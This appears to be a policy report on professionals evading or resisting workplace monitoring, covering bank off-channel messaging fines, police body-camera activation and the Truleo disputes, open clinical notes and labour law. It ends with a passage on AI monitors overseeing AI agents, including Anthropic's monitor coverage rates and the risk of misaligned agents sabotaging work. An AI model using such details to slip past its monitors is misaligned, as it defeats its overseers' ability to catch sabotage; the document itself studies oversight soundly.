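The largest documented case of professionals working outside the reach of monitoring comes from banking. On December 17, 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, in addition to a $75 million CFTC penalty. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email between at least January 2018 and November 2020, and the firm kept none of these messages. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the firm's policy against this, did the same. When the SEC demanded documents for other investigations, the firm frequently did not search employees' own devices, so investigators got some evidence late and some not at all.

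The SEC then looked at other firms, and in September 2022 eight of them, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS, agreed to pay it $125 million each (Fortune, 2022). The law firm Reed Smith notes that the SEC found unauthorised messages at almost every level of seniority, and that at many firms nearly everyone whose messages it sampled had sent some. Compliance Week puts the combined SEC and CFTC penalties since December 2021 at nearly $3.6 billion.

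Most of these employees were probably not hiding misconduct. JPMorgan admitted that the practice was not hidden within the firm, and the pandemic had sent staff home when messaging apps were already spreading. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* argues that the settlements showed how hard the rules are to follow. But a surveillance system misses private messages whatever the sender's motive, and when nearly everybody uses private apps, the few people hiding misconduct don't stand out.

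Some firms passed the cost on to their staff. Free Malaysia Today's *Morgan Stanley penalises employees up to US$1mil for WhatsApp breaches* (2023) cites two anonymous sources who said the bank's penalties ranged from several thousand dollars to more than $1 million, depending partly on the number of messages employees had sent, their seniority and any previous warnings. Firms were also searching employees' phones and personal computers to show regulators that they were enforcing the policy. Avoidance had therefore led to more monitoring, including of devices that held employees' private information.

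Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took a gentler approach. For its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), 11 wholesale banks reported staff breaches of their internal policies over the previous 12 months. Three banks reported none. The other eight reported 178, of which 131 came from three of them. People at director grade or above were involved in 41% of the breaches, but it is hard to say whether senior staff were more likely to break the policies without knowing how many staff hold those grades.

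These numbers are weak evidence of how much off-channel messaging took place. The FCA relied on the banks' own figures and did not inspect phones, and a breach of a bank's policy may not break the FCA's rules. The FCA warns that a high count may reflect good detection and that a low count does not show that a bank's controls work. Given what American investigators found when they sampled messages, a large bank that reports no breaches may be failing to detect them.

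Banks have started to look for signs of avoidance in the messages they do receive. Some have expanded their word lists to include phrases that suggest someone is about to switch to an unrecorded channel. Two of the 11 banks compare employees' use of approved apps with that of their peers and investigate anyone unexpectedly quiet. This is a sensible way to find a trader who has moved to WhatsApp, but a quiet trader may instead prefer the telephone or have become wary of writing anything down. If the bank treats a wary trader's silence as suspicious, it holds a chilling effect of its own surveillance against him.

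Making the recorded channels easier to use may help more. The FCA found that poor service from outside suppliers can discourage staff from using these channels, and that one transcription service was largely inaccurate. Most of the banks gave client-facing staff a work phone, in some cases a brightly coloured one that is easy to spot on a trading floor. The banks said their punishments could range from a reminder of the policy to dismissal, but the FCA found no evidence that they had used the most severe ones.

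US policy on off-channel communications changed after the SEC's leadership changed in 2025. In an April 2026 statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency counted 95 off-channel actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. It said that these cases "identified no direct investor harm" and that it had misallocated resources to them. Nicodemus (2026) reported that Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers the SEC would no longer prioritise cases involving only off-channel messages. The fund industry welcomed the change. Its trade association, the ICI, called the earlier penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

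The SEC has a point, since it collected billions of dollars without showing that the missing messages concealed much wrongdoing. But investigators would struggle to find harm in messages that nobody had kept, and in 2021 the SEC said that JPMorgan's failures had hindered several of its investigations. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign made firms try harder to comply. Firms must still keep business messages, so if fines become rare and staff return to private apps, that would suggest the fines had been working.

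### Cameras left off

Police officers often have an even simpler way to avoid the monitor, because they decide when to press record. In *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Katz and Huff (2022) examined more than 146,000 incidents involving officers with cameras in Phoenix between May 2017 and November 2018. The department at first required officers to start recording when they made contact with a member of the public, and they did so in 40% of incidents. After it told them to start when they set off for a call, the share rose to 73%.

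*Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), a research summary, reports that the new policy increased activation by 295%. That figure probably refers to the odds of activation, since the activation rate rose from 40% to 73%, which is less than double. The increase was about as large after the department announced the policy but before it took effect, so attention to camera use may have mattered as much as the rule.

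Officers recorded about 75% of incidents involving violence or property crime, but only 60% of stops and other types of call. They may have been avoiding scrutiny of stops, which they often choose to make. But they may also have forgotten to turn on the camera, since a stop can begin suddenly, without a drive to the scene that gives them time to remember.

Forgetfulness probably explains much of the missing footage. A simple change in timing coincided with a large rise in recording, and officers who had volunteered for a camera used it no more often than those required to wear one. Recording also varied by precinct, which suggests that colleagues' habits play a part. Katz and Huff caution against reading their results as causal. Katz put activation in Phoenix at about 90% by May 2022 (Hahne, 2022, *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation*).

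Differences in how much officers record are a problem for AI audit even when nobody is avoiding the camera. Men in Phoenix recorded about 70% of their incidents and women 59%, so their scores would be based on different shares of their work. Lawrence, McClure and colleagues (2019), in *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras*, found a wider spread among 40 officers in Anaheim, California, during their first six months with cameras, with the lowest average activation rate at 0%. An officer who records only her calmer encounters will probably get a higher professionalism score than a colleague who records everything.

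Late activation can also hide part of an encounter. Howard Center journalists analysed the edited videos of violent encounters that Phoenix's police publish. Their report for Cronkite News, *Phoenix police show violent encounters between officers and civilians in edited videos* (2025), found that nearly 30% of the videos had silent stretches because officers had not activated their cameras before they arrived. Software that scores transcripts cannot assess what was said during these stretches, which may include the officer's opening words. In the Oakland research, an officer's opening words predicted how a stop would end.

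Some gaps in body-camera footage are accidental. The criminologist Eric Piza told ABC15 that cameras fell off in 34% of the use-of-force cases he and his colleagues analysed in Newark, New Jersey (*Officers' body cameras all fell off during violent arrest*). A department that treated every gap as avoidance would wrongly accuse many officers, particularly those who had just been in a struggle.

Professionals may also have good reason to keep some things from a monitor. The Metropolitan Police Federation advised officers to be careful about carrying work devices off duty. If officers followed this advice, the main effect would be to keep their private lives out of the force's records.

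### Defensive notes

Doctors cannot switch off the medical record, but they can choose what to put in it. Nobody appears to have measured how clinicians' notes change when AI audits them. The nearest evidence comes from "open notes", the practice of letting patients read what clinicians write about them. The analogy is limited because clinicians writing for patients worry mainly about upsetting or confusing them, while clinicians writing for an AI monitor would worry about their employer, an insurer or a licensing body.

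*Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compares 453 notes written before three psychiatric clinics in Germany introduced open notes with 423 written afterwards. Ten clinicians wrote the notes, which concerned 97 patients. Raters scored each note for 16 language features on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (present). Demeaning language fell from an average of 1.60 to 1.21 and stigmatising language from 1.32 to 1.10, while comprehensible language rose from 2.47 to 2.73.

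It is an improvement by almost any standard when a psychiatrist stops insulting her patients in writing because they might read it, or when a trader stops passing on clients' secrets. The complaint that monitoring "changes how people talk" carries little weight until somebody shows that people have also stopped saying legitimate things.

In interviews for the German study, three of the 10 clinicians said they deliberately left certain things out of open notes, such as personal impressions, concerns about how treatment might go, or suicidality. One psychologist said she stressed the patient's strengths when writing for the patient and the risks when writing for colleagues. Five would include a suspected diagnosis only if they had already discussed it with the patient. Others thought a note should omit nothing important, and all 10 said at least some of their content had stayed the same.

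In this study, clinicians kept their standard notes in the hospital's internal system and could either copy them to the patients' portal or write a different version for it. Omitting a suicide risk could be dangerous if the next doctor relied on the portal note, but the warning might still have been in the record that colleagues read. The clinics also excluded patients with suicidal tendencies from the study, so the interviews describe what clinicians said they would leave out more than what patients' notes actually lacked.

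The language ratings cannot show whether clinicians leave things out of their notes, because a polite and readable note may still omit a crucial suspicion. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* (Rahimian, Warner and colleagues, 2021) measured the length and readability of notes at an American cancer practice, but these measures have the same limitation. A better test would compare the notes with what the clinician knew at the time.

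An AI audit could have a stronger chilling effect than open notes, because the record it examines may be the only one. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's chest pain is probably a strained muscle but wonders about a blood clot. If she writes down her concern about a clot and the patient turns out to have one, software could later flag the note as a warning she ignored. If she leaves it out, the audit may have nothing to flag, but the doctor on the next shift won't know anyone had considered a clot. However, audits such as the one in San Diego reward doctors for writing down their reasons, so they may encourage longer notes rather than more guarded ones.

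Clinicians' fears about open notes have often exceeded the problems they later reported. *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients* cites a pilot in three American health systems, published in 2012, in which few clinicians reported harm to their workflow or documentation. *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes* reports a survey of 613 clinicians after a federal law made open notes compulsory, in which 57.9% thought they were a good idea. Those who disagreed or were neutral were more likely to report that their charting had changed and took longer. The extra work may have turned them against open notes, or those who already disliked them may have noticed the burden more. These surveys also depend on clinicians recognising and admitting that they have become less candid.

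### Fewer stops and fewer words

For police, the most worrying chilling effect would be a drop in justified stops. Arrest and ticket counts from the Washington trial suggest that body cameras alone do not cause a large drop, although those counts would miss stops that ended in an informal warning.

AI scoring could have a larger effect, since officers know that the software will examine every stop they record. No study appears to have tested this in a department large enough to detect a modest fall in stops. Even if a study found a clear fall, researchers would have to judge whether officers should have made the missing stops. In New York, for example, the court would count a fall in stops made without reasonable suspicion as a success.

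The evidence on whether monitoring makes professionals speak less openly is not much better. The most striking example is the silence among surgical staff monitored by the OR Black Box, but the reports do not separate the effect of the AI from that of the cameras and microphones. Banks have recorded traders' phone lines for years, yet nobody appears to have published a study of whether traders speak less candidly on them.

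Schlund and Zitek came closer to isolating the effect of AI in two experiments at an American university. Groups of participants on a video call invented themes for a theme park, believing that either an AI or a research assistant was monitoring them. After three minutes, the monitor told them they were not producing enough ideas. Each person then worked alone on ideas for attractions. In the first experiment, participants with the AI monitor averaged 6.1 ideas, and those with the human monitor averaged 8.4. The second experiment used written messages in both conditions to make them more alike, and the averages were 6.2 and 7.7.

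The "AI" was an account that the researchers had labelled as one, so the difference came from what participants believed about their monitor. Participants may have held back odd ideas that they thought a machine would misjudge, which would be a chilling effect. But Schlund and Zitek interpret the difference as resistance, and a scolding from a machine may also have been more discouraging than one from a person. Participants in the second experiment felt less autonomy under the AI, but that did not statistically explain why they had fewer ideas. Neither experiment had an unmonitored group, so they cannot show how much either kind of monitoring reduced the number of ideas.

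The wish to resist monitoring was not very strong either. Schlund and Zitek asked 107 people to recall being monitored. Their desire to criticise, game or escape the monitoring averaged 3.5 out of 7 when AI monitored them and 2.9 when a person did. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale.

### Separating AI review from recording

No study of working professionals appears to have separated the effect of AI review from the effect of being recorded. The Truleo trials came close, but the software also scored the control group, so comparing the groups could miss a chilling effect that it had on both.

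A better trial would give every officer a camera and randomly assign whole stations to one of three arrangements: nobody watches footage without a specific reason, supervisors watch a sample, or AI scores all of it. Officers would have to know their station's arrangement, because a chilling effect depends on what people believe about the monitor. Feedback and penalties should be the same under supervisors and AI. Otherwise, a difference between the two might only show that officers fear harsher punishment.

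Researchers would then need to compare the recordings with dispatch logs, count the stops officers chose to make, and have people rate a sample of encounters without knowing which station each encounter came from. A hospital could run a similar trial on doctors' notes. With patients' consent, independent doctors could sit in on some consultations, list what a colleague would need to know, and check whether it appeared in the chart. The observers might make the doctors they watch more careful, but this effect should be about equal in wards with and without AI audit.

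Comparing recorded incidents with unrecorded ones would be misleading if officers tend to switch on their cameras when they expect trouble, because recorded incidents would then involve more force even if recording makes force less likely. Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2022), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Body-Worn Camera Activation*, addressed this problem in a trial of 436 Phoenix officers that covered officer-initiated activity, arrests, force and complaints. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that can use the random assignment of cameras to estimate the effect of switching them on. The method normally assumes that a camera affects an incident only if the officer activates it, which would be false if just wearing a camera made officers more cautious.

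A police department that cannot run a trial can still report its number of flags alongside the share of dispatched calls that have a complete recording. If both have fallen, the chief does not yet have good grounds to tell the city council that officers are behaving better, because missing recordings could also explain the drop in flags.

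## Unions, civil-liberties groups and the law on monitoring at work

Unions can sometimes get a monitoring system removed altogether. By September 2023, the police departments of Seattle and Vallejo, California, had cancelled their contracts with Truleo, which scores body-camera audio, after their unions objected (Open Vallejo, 2023).

### Vallejo

Vallejo's police chief, Shawny Williams, hired Truleo in 2021. The officers' union held a vote of no confidence in him as the city began working with the company, and he lost overwhelmingly. On January 28, 2022, the union's lawyers sent him a grievance and a cease-and-desist notice over the "unilateral implementation" of the software. Williams offered to meet and negotiate, but the opposition continued.

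Much of this account comes from emails obtained by Open Vallejo, a local news outlet. The city did not release the grievance letter, so the union's detailed arguments are not public.

Jason Ta, the deputy chief who oversaw the project, told a Truleo executive in May 2022 that the union was "not fond of the idea", according to the company's written record of the call. In September he stopped answering Truleo's emails, and he did not reply for more than a month. At the end of October, a company representative urged him to look at "risk events" that the software had flagged but supervisors had not yet reviewed. Ta said he would check soon. Less than a week later he became interim chief, and about a month after that he cancelled the agreement.

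The emails do not show why he cancelled. The claim that the software had begun to expose unprofessional officers, and that this caused a backlash, comes from private messages that a Truleo employee sent to Melissa Nold, a lawyer with several clients suing the city. Truleo had just lost a customer and had an interest in suggesting that the customer had something to hide.

The flags only weakly support the company's claim, because supervisors had not reviewed them and nobody could know how many were correct. Ta may have wanted to hide them, or to improve relations with a union that had turned against his predecessor. Neither the city nor the union answered Open Vallejo's questions.

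### Seattle

Seattle's police began a trial of Truleo in 2021. The department found it promising and renewed the contract on January 15, 2023, for two years and $400,000, according to Carter in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*.

Eight days later, an officer driving at 74 mph in a 25 mph zone struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old graduate student. Daniel Auderer, vice-president of the Seattle Police Officers Guild, went to check whether the driver was intoxicated, then phoned the guild's president, Mike Solan. Auderer's body camera recorded him laughing about Kandula's death and saying she had "limited value". He later said he had thought the call was private and had been mocking how lawyers would argue over a settlement.

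Axios mentioned Seattle's use of Truleo on January 30, and the technology news site GeekWire published a longer article on February 3. Solan complained in person to the police chief, Adrian Diaz. Solan later told a radio host that he had been "irate" and that the department ended the contract the same day. The formal cancellation came on February 7, about two weeks after the telephone call.

The department's explanation changed somewhat. In Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023), the department's research director, Loren Atherley, attributed the decision to reactions to the two articles. In September, the department told the Seattle Times that the articles had led the guild to file a labour complaint, and that it had cancelled because of labour concerns and the city council's apparent lack of interest. GeekWire attributed the decision to union pushback.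 These accounts are compatible, and union pressure almost certainly contributed, since both Solan and the department connect the cancellation to the guild's objections.

Critics have implied a worse motive, that the union's leaders wanted to get rid of the software before it exposed them. When the recording became public in September 2023, Joel Merkel, who co-chaired a police oversight commission, called the timing "suspicious". Open Vallejo reported that Truleo's software applies a "risk" label to recordings that contain certain words, including "dead", so it might have flagged Auderer's call.

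That remains an inference from the timing. No published record shows that Truleo flagged the call or that either man feared it would. Auderer said he did not know his camera was recording, although in the video he seems to notice at the end and switches it off. But a union president who learns from the press that his members' employer has been analysing their speech for two years has an obvious reason to complain that week, even if he also has other motives.

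Although the contract had been cancelled, an employee reviewing audio for the investigation into Kandula's death heard the recorded call and reported it.

### How well the officers' objections hold up

The unions' strongest complaint is about consultation. Solan told Axios that using the software was a change in working conditions that the department should have negotiated (*Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers*, 2023). Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, partly agrees. He told Open Vallejo that Vallejo and Seattle differed from his other customers because they had not met with their unions and explained the benefits.

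Consulting the unions might not have won their support. Months before the Truleo dispute, Vallejo's union had used the same argument to try to stop the city from appointing an interim police auditor, and it kept opposing Truleo after Williams offered to talk. A union that objects to a lack of consultation may want a say in the details, or it may want to delay any scrutiny. A city can find out which by making a specific offer, such as a limit on how supervisors use the scores.

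Secrecy did more damage in Seattle than in Vallejo, where the police announced the partnership in a press release. The Seattle department said it was testing whether the tool was viable. That might justify keeping individual scores from supervisors, but not keeping the whole project from the union. Scoring also cannot encourage officers to behave better if they don't know about it.

The distrust lasted for years. In June 2024, a Seattle police official referred an officer for investigation over a 2020 recording, which his camera had made by accident, of him mocking a radio advertisement while alone in his car. According to Seattle Red, a talk-radio site, officers suspected that the department had used AI to search for something to hold against him. The department denied using AI to find the recording and produced an email showing that a civilian manager had raised it while preparing it for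 release under a public records request. The investigators did not uphold the complaint. The department's explanation is convincing, but its earlier secrecy made the suspicion reasonable.

The same case illustrates the worry about error among Seattle's officers, who complained that software could not reliably tell a joke or a quotation from an officer's own opinion. Flagging every recording that contains the word "dead" would also catch a lot of ordinary police work, since officers attend deaths. Truleo's software is meant to identify recordings for a supervisor to check. This is a good safeguard if they do, but in Vallejo some flagged recordings were still waiting to be checked when the company wrote to Ta.

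Officers also object that they don't know what standard they have to meet. *Public Safety Worker Privacy Rights in the Age of AI* (Poulson, 2025), a presentation by a lawyer who represents police unions, quotes the 25-word rule for explanations from Truleo's help pages, so the company had published at least part of its standard. But nobody had negotiated that standard, and a department that adopts the label also adopts the company's idea of a good explanation.

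Discipline is the hardest point to settle. Poulson notes that Benchmark Analytics, which sells software that gives officers risk scores, once described supervisors using the scores to decide whether an officer needed counselling, training or dismissal. Its newer marketing focuses on officers' wellbeing and doesn't mention discipline. Poulson attributes the change to police departments' difficulty recruiting and keeping officers. The new marketing doesn't stop departments from using the scores as before.

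But a department could not defend a promise never to discipline anyone over something the software found. If a flag leads a supervisor to a recording of an officer beating a handcuffed man, the department has to act. The objection is sound when the score itself is the evidence, but much weaker when the score only led someone to the recording. Investigators could judge Auderer's words by listening to them, so a professionalism score would have added nothing.

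Officers have a weaker privacy objection than the public does, at least while they are in uniform and dealing with the public. Their objection is stronger for accidental recordings and private conversations. A human reviewer would seldom come across these, but software that processes every recording will.

Some union lawyers doubt that the software is worth having. Poulson argues that body cameras have not changed how police and the public interact, and asks what purpose AI would serve. The Washington trial supports his premise, but one possible reason for its result is that hardly anyone watches the footage, and AI review is meant to solve that problem. Tassone told Open Vallejo that by cancelling, Vallejo had gone back to reviewing "practically none of it". In a case study on its website, Truleo credits the software with a 30% fall in unprofessional language and a 36% fall in uses of force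 in Alameda, a city near Vallejo. Those figures come from the seller and compare the department only with its own past, so they are much weaker evidence than the randomised trials.

### The public's separate case

Civil-liberties groups also opposed Truleo in Seattle, but for different reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington was concerned about how much body cameras record about civilians, including people not suspected of a crime. Jennifer Lee, who worked on technology for the group, told Axios that the trial raised questions about the many ways police could use stored footage, including for surveillance.

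The ACLU of Colorado made a similar case when Aurora bought the software. Its policy strategist, Anaya Robinson, accepted in Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video* that analysing officers' voices could be useful, but objected that the software would also process the voices of civilians, who, unlike officers, have no training in staying calm under stress. Aurora's interim police chief, Art Acevedo, replied that the software would use a "voice print" of each officer to pick out the right speaker and automatically remove civilians' personal details.

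Robinson answered that software able to isolate an officer's voice can isolate anyone's, and that no regulation prevents it. Acevedo was describing how the department intended to use the software, while Robinson was worried about what it could do later, under another chief or after an update. A contract or local law banning voice prints of civilians would address much of his concern, whereas a chief's assurance does not bind the next chief.

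Deleting civilians' words protects their privacy but makes the audit less fair to officers, because it removes the context. One compromise would be to keep those words for the supervisor who reviews a flag but leave them out of any searchable database.

The unions and the ACLU were only partial allies. Solan told Axios that officers shared the ACLU's concerns about the public's privacy. But Carter reported that when Auderer's recording came out, the ACLU of Washington called the cancellation troubling and wanted more information about it. The group wanted the police to collect and analyse less data about civilians, and it did not want to shield officers from scrutiny.

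*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, the *Cardozo Law Review* evaluation of Truleo by Farhang Heydari and five colleagues, is more favourable to the technology. The researchers describe body-camera footage as the largest existing collection of data on policing and complain that it has done little to improve policing. They argue that departments adopted cameras to make officers accountable but increasingly use the footage to investigate members of the public. AI review could help shift its use back towards police accountability.

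They recommend independent testing, and also that elected bodies authorise such systems before the police use them and that the public has a continuing say in how they work. In Seattle, the city council turned down a request to fund Truleo, so the police department paid for it from a discretionary fund. By Carter's account, the department spent $220,500 on the contract, which was later cancelled, and had not recovered the money by March 2023. Aurora's council did vote for its contract, but approving a purchase does not amount to a public debate about the software's rules.

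*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* argues that the software will never reach its full potential while the police alone control the data. Its most ambitious proposal is to treat footage as "civic data", which would belong to the public instead of the police. Researchers and oversight bodies could use it, including to explore alternatives to policing.

Vallejo is a good example of the problem. One official could end the audit, and his department controlled the account that held the unreviewed flags. If an independent body had held the recordings, it could have continued the reviews.

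The proposal also creates a serious privacy risk, because body cameras record people in their homes, after assaults and during mental health crises, and each additional organisation with access could leak or misuse the recordings. Without strict limits on who could see what, it would make the ACLU's concern more pressing. A reasonable first step would be to let approved auditors analyse footage on a secure system without taking copies. Arnold Ventures, which has given money to Truleo, funded the evaluation, but the researchers called for public control and independent tests, which a vendor would probably not have asked for.

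### The duty to bargain in the United States

American employers generally have to bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the federal law for private employers, ruled in a 1997 case involving Colgate-Palmolive that this duty covers hidden workplace cameras. Police departments and public hospitals come under state laws instead. Most of these follow a similar pattern, but North Carolina bars public employers from signing union contracts.

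Whether a public employer must bargain before using AI to evaluate its staff is less settled. Poulson, who represents unions and so has no reason to understate their rights, says "probably yes" but describes the law as "quite sparse". Neither Vallejo nor Seattle appears to have produced a ruling on the question, because each department dropped the software first.

Sometimes an employer must negotiate with a union over whether to adopt a technology. In other cases it can decide alone but must negotiate over the effects on employees, which lawyers call impact bargaining. Poulson cites a New Hampshire case in which the state had to bargain over the impact of body cameras on its troopers, and broke the law by refusing to respond to the union's proposals.

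Impact bargaining would have let Seattle's guild negotiate the terms that matter most to an individual officer: who saw Truleo's scores, how officers could challenge them and whether they counted in discipline. It would probably not have let the guild veto Truleo.

A union can also give up some of its rights in a contract. The City of Seattle's *Agreement* with the guild, which runs until the end of 2027, recognises the city's right to introduce "automated methods". In a broad clause, each side also waives the right to demand bargaining on further subjects while the contract lasts. The city could argue that these provisions together let it bring back AI review without negotiating.

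The guild would have some recourse under the same agreement, which requires the city to put new performance standards before a joint committee of managers and union representatives and give the guild time to consult its members. A minimum professionalism score looks a lot like a performance standard, but the committee can only discuss it, not block it. The agreement's appendix on body-worn video does not mention AI, even though the two sides signed it after one of the best-known disputes over AI review.

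### Data protection and AI law

European law gives workers some protection whether or not they have a union. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars employers from relying on automation alone for decisions that significantly affect someone. The rule has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand human involvement and contest the decision.

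Since 2023, it has been harder for an employer to avoid this rule by having a manager sign each decision. That year, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a police force whose sergeants nearly always followed the software's rating might be making automated decisions, even if a sergeant signed every form.

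The GDPR also requires employers to carry out an impact assessment before they begin any data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Systematic scoring of employees would normally qualify. The employer must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion. Britain kept this wording after leaving the EU, and the Metropolitan Police considered consulting its officers but decided that it was "not required".

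Britain has since allowed employers to make significant decisions by automated means in more circumstances, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Employers must tell the people affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a police force would have less freedom to single out officers automatically using sickness records than using shift rosters. These individual rights matter more to British police officers because they cannot join a trade union.

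The EU's AI Act goes further than data protection law. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Software that analyses only transcripts probably falls outside it, even if it rates an officer's empathy. A product like TrustStat, which analyses tone of voice and has rated officers for calm, would be much more likely to break the ban if a European force used it on its officers.

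The Act classes other systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Vendors will have to document and test these systems. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee them and will have to keep their logs for at least six months. They will also have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, so a secret trial like Seattle's would be illegal. Public bodies such as police forces will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

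These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to December 2, 2027. Informing workers is also a weaker duty than negotiating with them, and some member states require more. In Germany, a private company's works council, elected by employees, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, so the employer cannot simply impose it.

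American states have been slower to regulate AI at work. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and has barred uses that discriminate. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, that would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. From January 1, 2027, businesses must follow the state privacy agency's rules on automated employment decisions, but these rules do not cover police departments.

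Laws that apply only to "decisions" may exclude a lot of AI auditing. If software chooses which recordings a sergeant watches, and the sergeant then decides what to do, an employer can argue that no automated decision took place, though an officer whose recordings are chosen every week may disagree.

### What unions have negotiated

Because the law leaves so much open, a union contract may give police officers more specific protection. But by the end of 2023, few contracts covered even ordinary camera footage. Ballotpedia's *Bargaining in Blue* (2024) examined contracts in all 50 states and the 100 largest cities, and found provisions on body cameras or their footage in four state contracts and 10 city contracts.

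Long Beach, California, has one of the clearest clauses on AI. A letter in the City of Long Beach's *Memorandum of Understanding* with its police union, which runs until September 2028, bars the department from relying on AI to evaluate or discipline officers until it has completed "any required" bargaining. Rich Chambers, the union's president, said in the Long Beach Post article *Long Beach police don't want AI evaluating their work* that he was not responding to any particular product. He opposed technology that would take over human employees' responsibilities and wanted a discussion before the department adopted any.

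The signed clause is narrower than the newspaper's description of it as a ban on using AI to flag possible misconduct in body-camera footage. The department could argue that it does not "rely" on AI if a supervisor watches each flagged recording and makes up her own mind, or that the law does not require bargaining in a particular case. The union would no doubt disagree, and an arbitrator might have to decide.

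Several other agreements could affect AI review, though some were not written with AI in mind:

| City | Term | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, California | No reliance on AI for evaluation or discipline until any required bargaining is complete | Whether a flag that a supervisor checks counts as reliance |
| Grand Rapids, Michigan | No discipline based on new monitoring technology for its first year, unless the union agrees | Whether the department can use first-year records later |
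| Coral Springs, Florida | Supervisors may not review footage solely to look for violations without a complaint or reasonable suspicion | Whether the limit covers software |
| Seattle, Washington | New performance standards go to a joint committee for discussion | Whether a score cut-off is a performance standard |
| Alameda, California | The city controls the technology it uses | How officers can challenge a score |

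The Grand Rapids term, in Law Insider's *In Car Video System*, is the closest of these to a coaching-only rule. A year without discipline would let a department measure how often the flags were wrong before they could hurt anyone. It would work better if the department also had to publish the error rate at the end, because otherwise the year could pass without anyone learning how reliable the flags were.

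The Coral Springs clause, in *Article 26 Body Worn Cameras*, protects officers from supervisors who search recordings with the "sole intent" of finding violations. Read strictly, it might not restrict software, since software is not a supervisor. A reading based on the clause's evident purpose would rule out scanning every recording for misconduct. Even then, a department could say that finding violations was not its sole intent because it was also looking for good conduct to praise.

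The City of Alameda's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives the city "complete control and discretion" over the technology of its work. Alameda has used Truleo, and its contract has no separate section on AI or cameras, so officers there would have to rely on their general rights to appeal against discipline. A department can therefore adopt AI review without a special agreement if its officers accept the software or at least don't oppose it. By contrast, the City of Tempe, in Arizona, has a separate article in its agreement that restricts the use of AI in reviewing body-camera video.

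Access to scores gets less attention in these agreements than it deserves. Under the City of Seattle's contract, the guild receives the investigation file before a disciplinary hearing, including physical evidence, which it can examine and test. The guild should therefore see an AI score if investigators put it in the file. This access would not help an officer who lost a promotion or a place on a specialist team because of a low score, since without a disciplinary case there would be no file.

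Union lawyers are asking for more protection. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Union*, Wexler (2025) advises police unions to seek the right to vet software before a department uses it, regular assessments, prompt notice of errors, access to the software's reports, and a ban on personnel decisions based solely on AI. Poulson offers a sample clause that would forbid employers to use AI to monitor, predict or evaluate officers' performance.

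Wexler's list is the better starting point for a department that wants to improve. Prompt notice of errors would be especially useful, because an officer who accepted a warning last year has no way of knowing that an update has since corrected the mistake that caused it. A total ban would protect officers from false flags, but would also limit supervisors to the tiny share of footage they can watch themselves.

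A ban on decisions based "solely" on AI is easier to agree on but restricts employers less, because hardly any employer will admit that no human was involved. A union proposal in talks with the City of San José would have stopped the city from using AI as the sole factor in hiring, promotion or discipline. *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026), addressed to unions of engineers, maintenance supervisors and managers, pointed out that city policy already prohibited emotion analysis and fully automated decisions made without meaningful oversight. A stronger term would require a human reviewer to examine the original recording and write down reasons that do not depend on the AI's score.

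None of the terms in the table limits how long a department may keep a score. Suppose an officer receives a low score in her first year because the software attributed a driver's swearing to her, and nobody notices the error. If the department keeps scores for her whole career, that score could count against her when she applies for promotion a decade later, by which time the department may have deleted the recording that would have cleared her. A contract could prevent this by requiring the department to delete a score no later than the recording behind it, unless the officer asks to keep both for an appeal.

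## What carries over to AI monitors that watch AI agents

AI developers now face much the same problem as police departments, because their AI agents produce more work than people can read. An agent may spend hours writing code, running experiments and changing computer systems, and it leaves a transcript of its instructions, actions and often its written reasoning. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that developers increasingly rely on agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models. Developers worry that a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could sabotage this work, so they have other AI models read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity for people to review.

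### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detail about its monitoring. In its 2025 pilot risk report, it listed security monitoring and monitoring of its coding tool and proposed code changes. By April 2026, when it published a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, it had a larger, multi-stage system.

Two monitors, both running on another Claude model, read the work of agents that employees use. The first reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning. It covers all output from the most common agent software and 5% of similar output from elsewhere. The second also reads the employee's instructions. It covers a quarter of the exchanges in which a common type of agent acts on something, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor flags.

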